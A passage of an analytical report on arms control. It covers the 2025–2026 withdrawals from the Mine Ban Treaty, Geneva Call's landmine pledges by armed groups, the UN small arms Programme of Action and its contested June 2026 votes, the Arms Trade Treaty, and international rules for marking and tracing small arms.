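Human Rights Watch has also reported that Ukraine used landmines in and around the city of Izium in 2022, when Russian forces held it. Ukraine has said it is investigating. This suggests that it felt some obligation, but the inquiry was still open three years later and did little to restrain anyone.

### What the five have done since

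Most of the known activity concerns production. Abramson reported that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines once their withdrawals were final, and he mentioned no such plans in Estonia or Latvia.

Polish officials said mine production could begin as soon as the notice period ended on 20 February 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by Common Dreams. Poland planned to lay the mines along its eastern border and possibly export some to Ukraine. The treaty would no longer bar Poland from exporting them, but Ukraine could not lawfully accept them.

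In December 2026 Global Rift still described the eastern allies as planning to lay mines. Their restraint so far is weak evidence that the norm still restrains them, because they have practical reasons to wait. Mines laid in peacetime would endanger a country's own farmers, hikers and border guards, and an army that can lay them quickly has good reason to keep them in a depot until an attack looks likely. The 1996 protocol still binds all five, so any minefield they lay must meet its rules.

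Lithuania had already left another humanitarian treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. The convention bans bombs, rockets and shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area, some of which fail to detonate and later act like mines. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 and on 6 March 2025 became the first state to leave. It had no cluster munitions, but its government argued that Russia was using them in Ukraine and that a small country should not rule out an effective defence against a larger army. Less than two weeks after Lithuania left, the Baltic and Polish ministers issued their joint recommendation on mines.

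The same threat explains both exits, so one did not necessarily cause the other. But Lithuania had shown its neighbours that a European democracy could leave a humanitarian treaty and face little more than criticism. Pressure on the cluster munitions ban continued, and *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reported new threats of procurement and proliferation.

### How the remaining members responded

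At least 22 members expressed deep concern about the withdrawals before they took effect, and about 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against them. None of the five governments changed its decision. When members met in Geneva in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns, while others denied that any military benefit could justify the human harm. In their final report, the members expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak.

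The members took a firmer line on Ukraine, which did not attend. They declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and asked Ukraine to keep working within it. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that had sent formal objections to the UN, according to *States Parties Affirm*, a statement by the mine-clearance organisation Norwegian People's Aid. The members were firmer with Ukraine because the five had used a right that the treaty gave them, whereas accepting a suspension would have let every member at war suspend the treaty too. Even so, they imposed no penalty on Ukraine, and several of the objecting governments continued to support its defence.

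Membership has since recovered slightly. The exits reduced it from 166 to 161, and Lebanon's accession brought it to 162. Lebanon acceded on 1 May 2026, and the treaty took effect for it on 1 November, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon* page. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) stressed that Lebanon made the commitment during a crisis, which shows that governments do not join only in quiet times. However, Lebanon has spent decades clearing mines that others laid, and its army does not plan to use mines to hold a long front, so it gave up less by joining than Finland would have by staying.

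The members met again in Geneva from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Zambia presiding, and faced a dispute between two states that had stayed in the treaty. Thailand accuses Cambodia of laying mines along their border, where the two armies clashed in July 2025. Cambodia denied this again on 3 December, according to the Cambodian news site CEN (2026). Cambodia also complained that Thailand was acting as accuser, investigator and judge while controlling the sites and the evidence, and said it would cooperate with a fact-finding mission under the treaty. Neither government has claimed that a border conflict entitles it to use mines.

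### Did the ban hold only where nobody needed mines?

Sceptics can read the withdrawals as proof that the ban worked only for states with little use for the weapon. Finland and Poland joined in 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed remote, and left when it no longer seemed so. On this view, a state that stays outside the treaty and uses mines makes restraint riskier for its neighbours, who must plan to fight without a weapon that the enemy will use against them. Once some of them leave, the others look exposed, which may be why the Baltic states and Poland coordinated their decision.

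Defenders of the ban point out that the five exits amount to 3 per cent of its 166 members. Campaigners told the December 2025 meeting that the actions of a few states did not diminish the treaty's achievement, according to Norwegian People's Aid (2025). The departing governments also presented their decisions as responses to an exceptional threat, and did not argue that mines were ordinary weapons.

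The 3 per cent figure makes the treaty look stronger than it is, since most members face no prospect of invasion and lost nothing by staying. Of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia, only Norway stayed. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, criticised Finland's decision and warned that weaker commitments in Europe would make it easier for others to use mines. But Norway's border with Russia is short and far from its main cities, so staying is less risky for Norway than it would have been for Finland.

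The public explanations are also weaker evidence of stigma than they seem, because Article 20 requires any withdrawing government to give its reasons. Governments' voluntary actions are better evidence. The Baltic and Polish ministers promised to protect civilians, Pevkur said there was no plan to acquire mines, and Ukraine looked for a legal basis for suspension rather than ignoring the treaty. These steps suggest that mines still carry a stigma, though not one strong enough to keep governments that feel threatened in the treaty.

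The evidence to the end of 2026 favours the sceptics on why the five states on Russia's border left the ban, and the defenders on why no member outside the region has followed. Thailand and Cambodia both remained members even though they fought each other.

States' later conduct could shift that balance. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if Norway left, or if members far from Russia began citing their own dangerous borders. It would also gain support if the five exported mines in large numbers or laid long-lived minefields in peacetime, because they would then be treating mines as ordinary equipment. The defenders' case would be stronger if Estonia and Latvia still had no mines after several years of being free to buy them, or if Finland and Poland kept theirs in storage and chose types that disable themselves even where the protocol does not require it.

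A return to the treaty would be informative only if it came while Russia still looked dangerous, because even sceptics would expect governments to give up mines once the threat had passed. Ukraine may provide the clearest test. After a ceasefire, mines would still help it guard a long front against a hostile army, so it would give up real military value if it resumed its obligations and destroyed its stock.

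## Armed groups and the landmine ban

Only states can join the Mine Ban Treaty, yet non-state armed groups lay many of the world's mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines recorded mine use by armed groups in 13 countries between mid-2024 and October 2025. Three of them (India, Myanmar and Pakistan) are outside the treaty. The other ten are members, so their governments have given up mines while fighting opponents who still use them. These ten are Colombia and nine African states, including Mali, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to ABC News, the 2026 survey found new use by armed groups in the same ten member states and again in India and Pakistan. Militias in Myanmar also use mines widely. These figures count countries rather than mines, and Russia's army may well have laid more mines than all these groups together.

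Some landmine law applies to armed groups. The restrictions in the 1996 protocol bind every side in a civil war if the state concerned has accepted them, and the Mine Ban Treaty requires its members to punish anyone who lays mines on their territory. But a rebel who already faces prison or death for taking up arms has little to fear from one more charge. Armed groups also do not help to draft treaties and so may not feel bound by them, according to a description of the problem in the online Burma Library.

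### The Deed of Commitment

Members of the landmine campaign founded Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, in 2000 to persuade armed groups to adopt the ban. Its main tool is the Deed of Commitment, a written promise that a group makes in its own name. According to Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?*, the group's political and military leaders sign the deed, and Geneva Call countersigns as a witness. The government of the Canton of Geneva keeps the document. When the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, a southern Sudanese rebel movement, signed in October 2001, its head of external relations and a senior cantonal official attended the ceremony in Geneva (Geneva Call, 2001). Unrecognised governments can sign too. *Geneva Call, Puntland State of Somalia Adhering to a Total Ban*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints the deed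 of a self-governing Somali region.

In the standard deed published by Geneva Call (2023), the group rejects the idea that "revolutionary ends or just causes" excuse inhumane methods. It promises never to use, make, acquire, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, and to destroy any it has. It also agrees to help with clearance and assistance to victims, to give its fighters the necessary orders, and to punish those who disobey. The deed is stricter than the treaty because it also covers anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off and does not let a group keep mines for training.

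Geneva Call relies first on the group's own reports about its orders, its stocks and the mines it has destroyed. Staff visit the area to check these reports, and also collect information from local organisations, clearance teams and Landmine Monitor's researchers. If someone alleges a breach, Geneva Call asks the group's leaders for an explanation and compares it with other accounts. In a serious case, it can send a verification mission to inspect the site and interview witnesses. The group has promised to allow these missions, but the government has not, and the road to the site often crosses government-controlled territory.

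If a mission confirms a breach, Geneva Call presses the leaders to discipline those responsible and prevent another. It cannot fine anyone or impose sanctions. Somali faction leaders acknowledged in the deed they signed at Eldoret, Kenya, in November 2002 that the organisation may publicise their "compliance or non-compliance" (Geneva Call 2002). Publicity works only on a group that cares about its reputation abroad, and a group that Geneva Call has shamed may stop answering its questions.

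By September 2017, 49 armed movements had signed the mine deed, according to Geneva Call's *Adoption of the Mine Ban Convention* (2017). That total is cumulative, so it includes former armed movements such as the SPLM/A, which has governed South Sudan since independence in 2011. Geneva Call also has deeds on children, sexual violence, health care and starvation, so its larger totals include groups that never promised anything about mines.

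### Polisario, the MILF and the problem of proof

The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara from Morocco, signed the mine deed in November 2005. It had taken many of its mines from Moroccan minefields. Between 2006 and January 2019 it destroyed 20,493 anti-personnel mines in eight stages, and Geneva Call describes the last stage as the end of the group's stockpile. No other signatory has reported destroying as many, although treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million. Observers could count the mines Polisario presented for destruction, but they could not be sure it had kept none.

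Polisario gave up its mines during a ceasefire that lasted from 1991 to November 2020, so for most of that time they had little military value. Its conduct since fighting resumed is more informative. Morocco is still outside the treaty, and neither the 2025 nor the 2026 survey names Western Sahara among the places where armed groups laid new mines. The surveys are good evidence that Polisario has complied, but its compliance has not been severely tested, because the two sides mostly fight at long range, where anti-personnel mines are of little use.

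The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines, signed a commitment against anti-personnel mines in 2000, according to the ICRC's *Philippines, commitment of non-state armed groups against anti-personnel landmines*. Whether it kept that commitment is disputed. In August 2008 a draft peace agreement collapsed and heavy fighting resumed. The Philippine army accused the MILF of laying anti-personnel mines, which the MILF denied. Geneva Call sent a verification mission in November 2009, with the cooperation of both sides. The team concluded that someone had used anti-personnel mines in some of the incidents, but could not establish who.

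That finding does not establish whether the MILF violated the deed. Many months had passed since some of the explosions, and home-made devices seldom carry factory markings that investigators can trace. The deed also forbids a bomb set off by a passer-by but allows the same bomb if a fighter watches the road and detonates it himself, and the crater may look the same in both cases. Even so, the MILF accepted an outside inspection while the conflict was unresolved. At that time, no member of the Mine Ban Treaty had received a fact-finding mission under the treaty.

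Governments' accusations can also be wrong. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which fought the Turkish state for four decades, signed the mine deed in 2006. In May 2009 a mine killed Turkish soldiers near Çukurca, in south-eastern Turkey, and the army blamed the PKK. Civilian prosecutors later concluded that the mine belonged to the army and that a Turkish commander had ordered troops to plant it.

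The Somali deeds of 2002 came closer to failing outright. UN investigators monitoring the arms embargo on Somalia later reported that some signatory factions had acquired mines. The leaders had signed during a peace conference, when promising required little of them. Many of their factions then split or dissolved, leaving nobody who could enforce the promise or be held responsible for breaking it.

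### Improvised mines

The treaty bans both factory-made and improvised mines, which are home-made devices that the victim sets off. But its pressure on manufacturers and exporters has little effect on people who build mines in a workshop from commercial materials. In recent years armed groups have made such mines in Colombia, Egypt, Gaza, India, Myanmar and Yemen, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

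Improvised mines caused 2,077 recorded casualties in 2024, a third of the total and about 540 more than factory-made anti-personnel mines caused. At least 25 treaty members have known or suspected contamination from improvised mines. Citing the 2026 survey, MAG reports that growing use of improvised mines is adding to contamination in areas already heavily mined, and that clearance teams returned less land to use in 2025 than the year before.

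The 2,077 casualties are only a rough guide to what armed groups are doing now. Some of the victims stepped on devices from earlier wars, left by groups that had since lost their territory or come to power. Armed groups also lay captured factory-made mines, and casualties from those fall into a different category. BNI reports that in Myanmar, both the resistance forces formed after the 2021 coup and the older ethnic armies have laid mines, some of them improvised. Myanmar's army also lays mines, so researchers often cannot tell whose mine injured a villager.

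### Why some groups sign and others do not

A movement that hopes to govern has reasons to look like a government. Signing a landmine pledge in Geneva, before officials, lets its leaders present themselves as able to take on and keep an international obligation. This probably mattered a good deal to Polisario, which claims to represent a state and could point out that Morocco had made no such promise.

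Armed groups also have reasons to sign because mines harm their own side. Groups often recruit from villages near their own minefields, and the villagers' cattle and children set off the mines. Fighters who move at night without maps also step on mines their own side laid. A group with these problems may want to stop using mines anyway, and the deed gives its leaders a written rule to cite against field commanders who favor them.

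A government's promise can matter too. Sudan signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 but did not ratify it until 2003, two years after the SPLM/A made its own commitment. With both sides bound, neither could say it needed mines because the other had them. But the peace talks at the time may explain both decisions, so the rebels' commitment did not necessarily lead Sudan to ratify.

Most of the heaviest users of landmines have not signed the deed. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) highlights mine use by armed groups in the Sahel, Colombia, India, Pakistan and Myanmar. In the Sahel, the main users are affiliates of al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The deed offers signatories the approval of an international order that these groups reject. In Colombia, the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) laid mines for decades to slow a better-equipped army and never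 signed. Most of its fighters stopped laying mines when they disarmed under the 2016 peace agreement.

Military need, as well as ideology, can keep an armed group from renouncing mines. The Karen National Union, one of Myanmar's oldest ethnic armed organisations, signed Geneva Call's deeds on children and sexual violence in 2013 but not the one on mines, and its fighters continued to use mines. It was evidently willing to make humanitarian promises, but not to give up a weapon that helped it hold territory against a stronger army.

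### Does signing make an armed group more respectable?

Some governments object that the deed gives rebels undeserved standing. Turkey protested when the PKK signed it, and several treaty members have argued that outsiders should obtain a government's consent before approaching an armed group on its territory. In the United States, the objection has legal force. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that Congress could make it a crime to train designated terrorist organisations, even in using international law to settle disputes peacefully. The PKK was one of the groups the plaintiffs wanted to train.

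Geneva Call replies that the deed itself states that signing does not affect a group's legal status, a principle taken from the Geneva Conventions' rules on civil war. The organization presents itself as neutral and does not judge a group's cause. It also argues that in territory armed groups control, only their own commanders can order fighters to stop laying mines, and that requiring government consent would often rule out talking to those commanders. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes armed groups expanding this territory, at times faster than weakened state institutions can respond.

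The reply is convincing on legal status but less so on political standing. If groups sign partly to gain respectability, and Geneva Call's ceremonies help to attract them, then signing the deed must give them some. A better defence is that the benefit is small and depends on conduct, since a group that breaks its promise can look worse than one that never made it. This defence works only if someone can prove the breach, which the MILF case shows is difficult.

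### Changed conduct or a club of the restrained?

Even a perfect compliance record would not prove that the deed changes behaviour because, as with the treaty, those with the least use for mines give up the least by signing. By January 2019, Geneva Call had engaged more than 120 groups and unrecognised authorities, and about half had signed at least one deed. Comparing those that signed with those that did not would partly measure differences that existed before any of them signed.

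There is some evidence against a pure selection effect. Geneva Call (2007) reported that many of the 34 groups that had then signed the mine deed had been involved in using mines, so the signatories were not just groups that had never used them. Ten years later, its legal adviser judged that the signatories had "mainly respected their commitments". In *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (2011), Bongard and Somer argue from the same experience that such arrangements can improve compliance with at least some humanitarian norms. All these assessments come from Geneva Call or its staff, who know the groups best but have an interest in the deed's success. A group may also have stopped using mines because of a ceasefire and signed afterwards.

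In *International Conventions and Nonstate Actors* (2018), Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, Simon Hug and colleagues modelled signing as a strategic choice in which a government and its armed opponents each respond to what they expect the other to do, and tested the model on the mine deed. Their results suggest that neither side's decision can be understood without the other's. A group may stop laying mines because it signed, because the government changed its policy, or because both sides expect a settlement. Someone who only compared mine use before and after signing would credit the deed in all three cases.

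The destruction of stocks is the strongest evidence that the deed has had an effect. A group that had merely lost interest in mines could have left them in storage, available if war returned. Polisario destroyed more than 20,000 mines and has since gone back to war without them. The deed has had little influence over groups that still depend on mines to hold ground, as in Myanmar, or that do not want the approval it offers, as in the Sahel. Most current mine-laying by armed groups is in places like these, so even full compliance by every signatory would not stop most of it.

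## The UN small arms programme and the objections of the United States

In July 2001, less than four years after states signed the mine ban treaty in Ottawa, governments met at the UN in New York to negotiate rules on small arms. Unlike the states behind the mine ban, they worked by consensus and included the United States, Russia and China. They agreed on the Programme of Action, a list of measures against illicit small arms that applies to every UN member, including the states that reject the mine treaty. In return for that coverage, its supporters accepted that it would not be legally binding and gave up two of the rules they most wanted.

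### What the programme asks of governments

Each government agrees to make the illicit production, trade and possession of small arms a crime under its own law. It should license exports and ask for end-user certificates, in which the buyer states who will receive the guns and why. It should also regulate brokers, who arrange arms deals without necessarily handling the goods. Governments also commit to have guns marked, keep records, guard stockpiles, disarm fighters after a war and destroy most of the guns they seize. Richer states promise money and training to poorer ones.

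SEESAC (2026), a UN Development Programme body that helps governments in south-eastern Europe control guns, describes the programme as politically binding. Phrases such as "where appropriate" soften many of the commitments, and the text never defines small arms. Governments report on their progress voluntarily, and no inspector checks the reports. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, asked for the 2026 reports by 15 May but kept the submission portal open after that date. States review the programme at short meetings, usually every two years, and at a longer conference every six years. In 2005 they added an instrument on tracing, which is also only politically binding.

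### What the United States kept out

On the first day of the 2001 conference, John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, said the United States would not accept limits on civilian possession of guns, which he linked to the constitutional right to bear arms, or any rule that confined the arms trade to governments. He also rejected constraints on lawful manufacture and trade, UN support for advocacy groups, and a mandatory conference to review the programme.

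The draft asked governments only to consider seriously whether to prohibit private ownership of small arms designed for military use, which would not have affected hunting rifles. The United States still refused, and both this passage and the one allowing transfers only to governments were removed. African states, which had pushed hardest for them, gave way at the end of the conference. Its president, the Colombian diplomat Camilo Reyes, said publicly that the two provisions had failed "due to the concerns of one State". The final text did schedule a review conference for 2006, which Bolton had opposed.

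The other governments could have voted, or left to negotiate among themselves as the mine campaign's supporters had done, but they had reason to hesitate. When a country adopts a mine ban, at least its own army stops laying mines. A country flooded with smuggled guns depends on what exporters do, and the United States was the largest arms exporter and a likely source of aid.

### Should governments be allowed to arm rebels?

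Supporters of the ban on transfers to non-state armed groups had recent wars in mind. Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, supplied weapons to rebels in Sierra Leone who killed and mutilated civilians on a large scale, and an international court later convicted him of aiding their crimes. A government that buys guns can sign an end-user certificate and be held accountable for them later, whereas a rebel movement may split, lose its depots or sell its surplus, and its guns remain in circulation after the war. Supporters could also cite existing law, since the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the United States had violated the rule against intervention by arming and training the Contra rebels in Nicaragua.

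Bolton replied that a ban would prevent outsiders from helping an oppressed group defend itself against a genocidal government. In his view, whether a group was a government was a poor guide to whether it would use weapons responsibly. The objection has some force, since governments have carried out many of the worst massacres and a ban would protect their monopoly on arms. The United States also wanted to stay free to arm movements it favoured, as it had done in Afghanistan in the 1980s. The term "non-state" was also unclear, since it could include private gun dealers or, if China's view prevailed, the authorities in Taiwan.

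Later experience favours the ban's supporters on the risk of diversion. In *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017), Conflict Armament Research, a group that documents weapons in war zones, found that Islamic State had obtained some of the arms that the United States and Saudi Arabia bought in eastern Europe, apparently for Syrian opposition forces. One anti-tank weapon went from a European factory to Islamic State fighters in Iraq within about two months. The suppliers had presumably tried to choose recipients they trusted, but they still lost control of the weapons.

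That does not resolve the case of a people facing extermination. An exception for transfers approved by the UN Security Council would cover it in principle, but a permanent member could veto the approval to protect an ally. The disagreement is therefore about whether each government should judge for itself which rebels deserve weapons. West Africa had suffered most from the lack of a ban, and its states decided that governments should not. Their 2006 convention on small arms adopted the rule that had failed in New York, banning transfers to non-state actors unless the importing member authorises them.

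### Gun owners organise, and the 2006 review fails

Supporters of gun control were opposed by a mass movement, which the mine campaign was not, because millions of Americans own guns while hardly any civilians own landmines. Many American gun owners belong to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which obtained accreditation at the UN in the 1990s and worked with gun owners and manufacturers abroad through the World Forum on Shooting Activities. Bob Barr, a congressman and NRA board member, was part of the American delegation in 2001.

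Supporters of controls had their own network, the International Action Network on Small Arms (IANSA). It still coordinates civil society groups at the UN meetings, and its *Ninth Biennial Meeting of States on the Programme of Action* lists mine-clearance charities such as MAG and the HALO Trust among the organisations involved. The political scientist Clifford Bob compared the two sides in *The Global Right Wing and the Clash of World Politics* (2012), arguing that scholars had paid too much attention to campaigns that succeed in creating rules and too little to rival networks that work just as hard to stop them.

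Before the 2006 review conference, the NRA told its members that the UN planned a global gun ban, and tens of thousands of protest letters arrived. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, felt obliged to tell delegates that they were not negotiating such a ban. The NRA's claim was false, since the conference agenda concerned illicit trade. The fear that the process might eventually lead to a ban was less far-fetched, because the 2001 draft had mentioned private ownership.

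The conference ended without an agreed text. The United States again rejected language on civilian possession and transfers to non-state groups, and it opposed rules on ammunition and further review meetings. Other governments, including Cuba, India, Iran and Pakistan, resisted common standards for exports. Because the conference required consensus, several governments with different complaints could block the same document, so the NRA was not solely responsible for the outcome. The process continued because the General Assembly, which can decide by majority, scheduled new meetings with only the United States voting against.

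### The Arms Trade Treaty

Supporters of stricter export rules had already begun work on a treaty that would cover conventional arms from tanks to pistols. The Obama administration joined the negotiations in 2009 on condition that they operate by consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Its sponsors took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3. The United States voted in favour, while Russia and China abstained.

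The Arms Trade Treaty forbids members to transfer weapons that they know would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, members must assess the risk of serious abuses and refuse if that risk is "overriding", a word that leaves governments much discretion. They must also try to prevent diversion. The treaty does not ban transfers to non-state groups, and its preamble recognises lawful private ownership for sport and similar purposes.

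Those concessions did not win over American gun owners' groups. In March 2013, before the treaty was finished, the Senate voted 53 to 46 for a budget amendment against joining it. Ratification needs a two-thirds vote in favour. The United States signed the treaty that September, but President Trump announced at the NRA's annual meeting in April 2019 that he was withdrawing the signature. President Biden did not restore it.

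China acceded to the treaty in 2020. It had to concede little on this point because it already said that it sold arms only to governments. Russia has never signed. One of its complaints is that the treaty doesn't prohibit transfers to unauthorised non-state groups, although Russia later armed separatists in eastern Ukraine. Members now also face a shortage of money and staff. Control Arms' *CSP12 Document Summaries* (2026) describes plans for a five-year strategy, due for adoption by 2027, to help the treaty's institutions set priorities within those limits.

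### The votes of June 2026

About 140 states met in New York from 1 to 5 June 2026 to review the Programme of Action, according to Pax Christi International's *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States*. The Catholic peace organisation's observer found most of the week constructive. A group of technical experts met for the first time and discussed topics including plastic and 3D-printed guns.

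On the last afternoon, the chair, Australian ambassador James Larsen, still had no final text to circulate. He was negotiating with "an extremely small number of delegations", according to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026). After a break, the secretariat read out late changes. One made the proposed measures "subject to the respective constitutional and legal systems of states", whereas the earlier draft had listed those systems among things to bear in mind. The change let any government cite its own laws as a reason to do less, but it did not produce consensus.

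The United States asked for separate votes on three paragraphs, none of them about who may own or receive a gun:

- Paragraph 9 dealt with aid. The American delegate wanted it to stress that states should meet their commitments without continuing help from donors.
- Paragraph 12 could be read, in the American view, as support for considering something other than merit in hiring and promotion. The delegate objected to this while supporting the protection of women and girls.
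- Paragraph 62 mentioned technology transfer, and the United States feared that others would treat this as an obligation.

Iran asked for votes on paragraphs 6 and 28, which mentioned the maritime side of the illicit trade. It said this expanded the programme beyond what states had agreed. It also asked for a vote on the whole document and complained that the text did not properly reaffirm that the measures were voluntary or address "unilateral coercive measures", its term for sanctions.

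Belgium, South Africa, Ghana, Colombia and Nigeria wanted the text to be decided as a whole. Larsen applied Rule 40 of the meeting's procedure, which lets a delegation ask for parts of a proposal to be decided separately but requires a vote on that request if anyone objects. The request failed, with 3 votes in favour, 94 against and 24 abstentions. The meeting then adopted the text by 128 votes to 1, with 1 abstention.

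Larsen announced the totals without saying which countries cast the last two votes. The United States probably voted against and Iran probably abstained. Shooting News Weekly's *'We Have Lawyers'*, an account written for NRA members, reports that the American delegation formally objected to adopting the whole document. The American statement after the vote is less clear, because it only dissociated the country from about a dozen paragraphs. Iran had said that it could not join a consensus.

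The United States protested that the chair had misread the rules. It argued that it had made three proposals, each for a vote on one paragraph, so there was no single proposal to divide and Rule 40 did not apply. It also said that the rules entitle a state to a vote when a matter of substance comes up for voting, and that earlier meetings had allowed votes on paragraphs. Iran also rejected the chair's reading.

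The 2018 review conference did set a precedent by voting on paragraphs about ammunition. But Rule 40 describes the United States' request fairly exactly, since the three paragraphs were parts of one draft. If nobody objected to the earlier paragraph vote, it does not show that a state can insist on one when others object. Shooting News Weekly presents the outcome as a manoeuvre by the chair and UN lawyers and leaves out the vote in which 94 states rejected the request. The meeting did hurry, waiving a rule that would have deferred voting for 48 hours while delegates sought agreement, though neither the United States nor Iran objected to the waiver.

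On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted the annual resolution supporting the programme by 178 votes to 1, with no abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against, according to the Japanese news report *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The resolution had passed without a vote from 2022 to 2025. The United States also cast the only vote against a resolution on the Arms Trade Treaty, which passed the same day by 151 to 1 with 25 abstentions. The United Nations' *Illicit trade in small arms and light weapons in all its aspects* lists China among the sponsors of a draft of the small arms resolution. Russia is not on that list, but it did not vote against either resolution.

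The United States also cast the only vote against the small arms resolution in the last years of the Bush administration, then rejoined the consensus under Obama. The 2008 biennial meeting also adopted its report by vote, with Iran and Zimbabwe abstaining.

### What did inclusion buy?

The programme gave officials in almost every country a common list of tasks and a reason to report on them. Most UN members have reported at least once, though many do so irregularly. New laws followed in some areas. By 2007, UN experts counted about 40 states with specific laws on arms brokers, roughly twice as many as in 2001. The programme does not explain the whole increase, since a 2003 European Union rule separately required member governments to regulate brokers.

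Aid is easier to connect to the programme. A UN fellowship created through the annual resolution began in 2025 and trains 15 officials from each of four regions. 日本時事新聞 notes that the organisers cut the classroom part to three weeks in 2026. Japan gave two million dollars in 2019 to a UN fund for small arms work. The United States has paid for much of the destruction of surplus weapons abroad, but it would probably have done some of this without the programme because it wanted to keep portable missiles away from terrorists.

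There is little evidence that the programme reduced the number of illicit guns. Nobody had a reliable count in 2001, and there still isn't one. National reports list laws, training courses and seizures, but a rise in seizures can mean either better policing or more smuggling. The growth in civilian gun ownership since 2001 does not prove that the programme failed, because much of it comes from lawful purchases in the United States, which the programme was never meant to limit. A fair test would compare the supply of illicit guns in similar countries that carried out the programme to different degrees, but the countries with the worst trafficking usually have the weakest records.

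The 2001 bargain looks worse since the 2026 votes. African governments gave up the two provisions to keep the United States in the consensus, but the United States has now left it and the provisions are still missing. The majority could try to restore them by vote at the 2030 review conference. The stronger text would have no legal force, and the United States, the largest arms exporter, would oppose it. The majority would still need US cooperation to stop guns at their source. The new expert group must agree its recommendations by consensus, so the United States can still block them.

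## Marking and tracing small arms

The tracing instrument that governments added to the UN small arms programme in 2005 is much more specific than the programme. It covers what marks a factory should put on a gun, how long officials should keep records of it, and what governments should tell each other when they find that the gun is held illegally. Like the programme, it applies to every UN member but is not legally binding.

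### What the International Tracing Instrument requires

Under the UN General Assembly's *International instrument to enable States to identify and trace* (2005), usually called the International Tracing Instrument, each state should make manufacturers put a unique mark on every weapon when it is made, showing the maker's name, the country of manufacture and a serial number. The model, calibre and year are optional. States whose factories already combined simple geometric symbols with a code, as China's did, could keep that system if other states could readily identify the country from it.

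The mark must be readable without tools, durable and, as far as technically possible, recoverable after someone tries to remove it. It belongs on a part whose destruction would permanently disable the gun. This is usually the part that holds the firing mechanism, called the frame on a pistol and the receiver on a rifle.

An importing state should, "to the extent possible", add a simple mark showing its own country and, where possible, the year. When a government passes guns from its own stocks to civilians, it should mark them to show which country they came from.

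States should keep records indefinitely if they can. The minimum is 30 years for manufacturing records and 20 years for all others, including imports and exports. A company that closes should hand its records to the state.

A government can ask another government to trace a gun found on its territory that it considers illicit. It must explain why it considers the gun illicit and, if possible, how it was found. It also gives the markings, type and calibre, and says how it will use the answer. The other government should acknowledge the request within a reasonable time, but the instrument sets no deadline. It may delay, limit or refuse an answer for reasons of national security, if the answer would compromise a criminal investigation or break confidentiality laws, or if the requesting state cannot keep the information confidential. It has to say which reason applies. These grounds are broad,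 and a government could cite national security to withhold information about almost any arms deal.

The instrument does not cover ammunition, which the negotiators left to a separate UN process. This is a serious gap because fighters have to keep replacing ammunition, so a recent cartridge can point to a current supplier even when the rifle that fired it is decades old. In *Stray Bullets* (2024), Conflict Armament Research found that a growing share of the ammunition recovered from jihadist groups in the central Sahel was made less than ten years before its diversion.

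The instrument mostly restated existing standards on marking and record-keeping. The Small Arms Survey (2006) judged that it went well beyond them on cooperation between governments, and called the instrument as a whole a modest but important step.

### One rifle, from seizure to diversion

Suppose soldiers take a Kalashnikov-type rifle from a captured fighter, and an officer photographs it and copies down its marks. Nicolin, Domit and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technological Developments in Small Arms* that officers can mistake the letter I for the number 1, or copy another number on the gun instead of the serial number.

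The officer then has to identify the maker. Factories in many countries have produced nearly identical Kalashnikovs, and two factories may have used the same serial number. Interpol offers a reference table of models and their makers. The marks may also be false. The Turkish manufacturer Girsan confirmed that a pistol marked with its name was an unlicensed copy, according to Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing*. About 2 per cent of the weapons the group traces are counterfeit, and the share is much higher in West Africa and Afghanistan.

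Next, the officer's government writes to the state where the rifle was made. If the rifle has an import mark, the government can skip some of the chain and write to the importing state. In this example, the factory's records show that it sold the rifle to another country's army in 1998. The government sends a second request to that army, whose records show that it issued the rifle to a garrison that rebels overran in 2012. The army was the last lawful holder, and the rifle was diverted when the garrison fell. If the army had sold the rifle abroad, the government would have needed to send a third request.

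In 2003, UN investigators in Liberia saw that both President Charles Taylor's troops and the rebels fighting them had large numbers of Serbian-made M70 rifles, according to the Small Arms Survey (2009). They copied some of the serial numbers and sent them to the defence ministry in Belgrade, which cooperated. The rifles came from shipments that a Belgrade company had flown to Liberia in 2002, despite a UN embargo, using false papers that named Nigeria as the buyer. If the investigators had relied on the export papers alone, they would have looked for the point of diversion in Nigeria, which never received the guns.

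### Why most traces fail

A trace fails if any of its steps fails. The table illustrates how quickly the losses accumulate, using an invented success rate of 70 per cent.

| Step (illustration only) | Chance that the step succeeds | Traces still going |
|---|---|---|
| Read the marks and identify the gun | 70% | 70% |
| Get an answer from the state of manufacture or import | 70% | 49% |
| Find the records | 70% | 34% |
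| Identify the last lawful holder and the point of diversion | 70% | 24% |

When each of the four steps works 70 per cent of the time, only about 24 per cent of traces succeed (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24). Better marking alone would raise this only to 34 per cent, even if officers identified every gun correctly. For half of all traces to succeed, every step would have to work about 84 per cent of the time.

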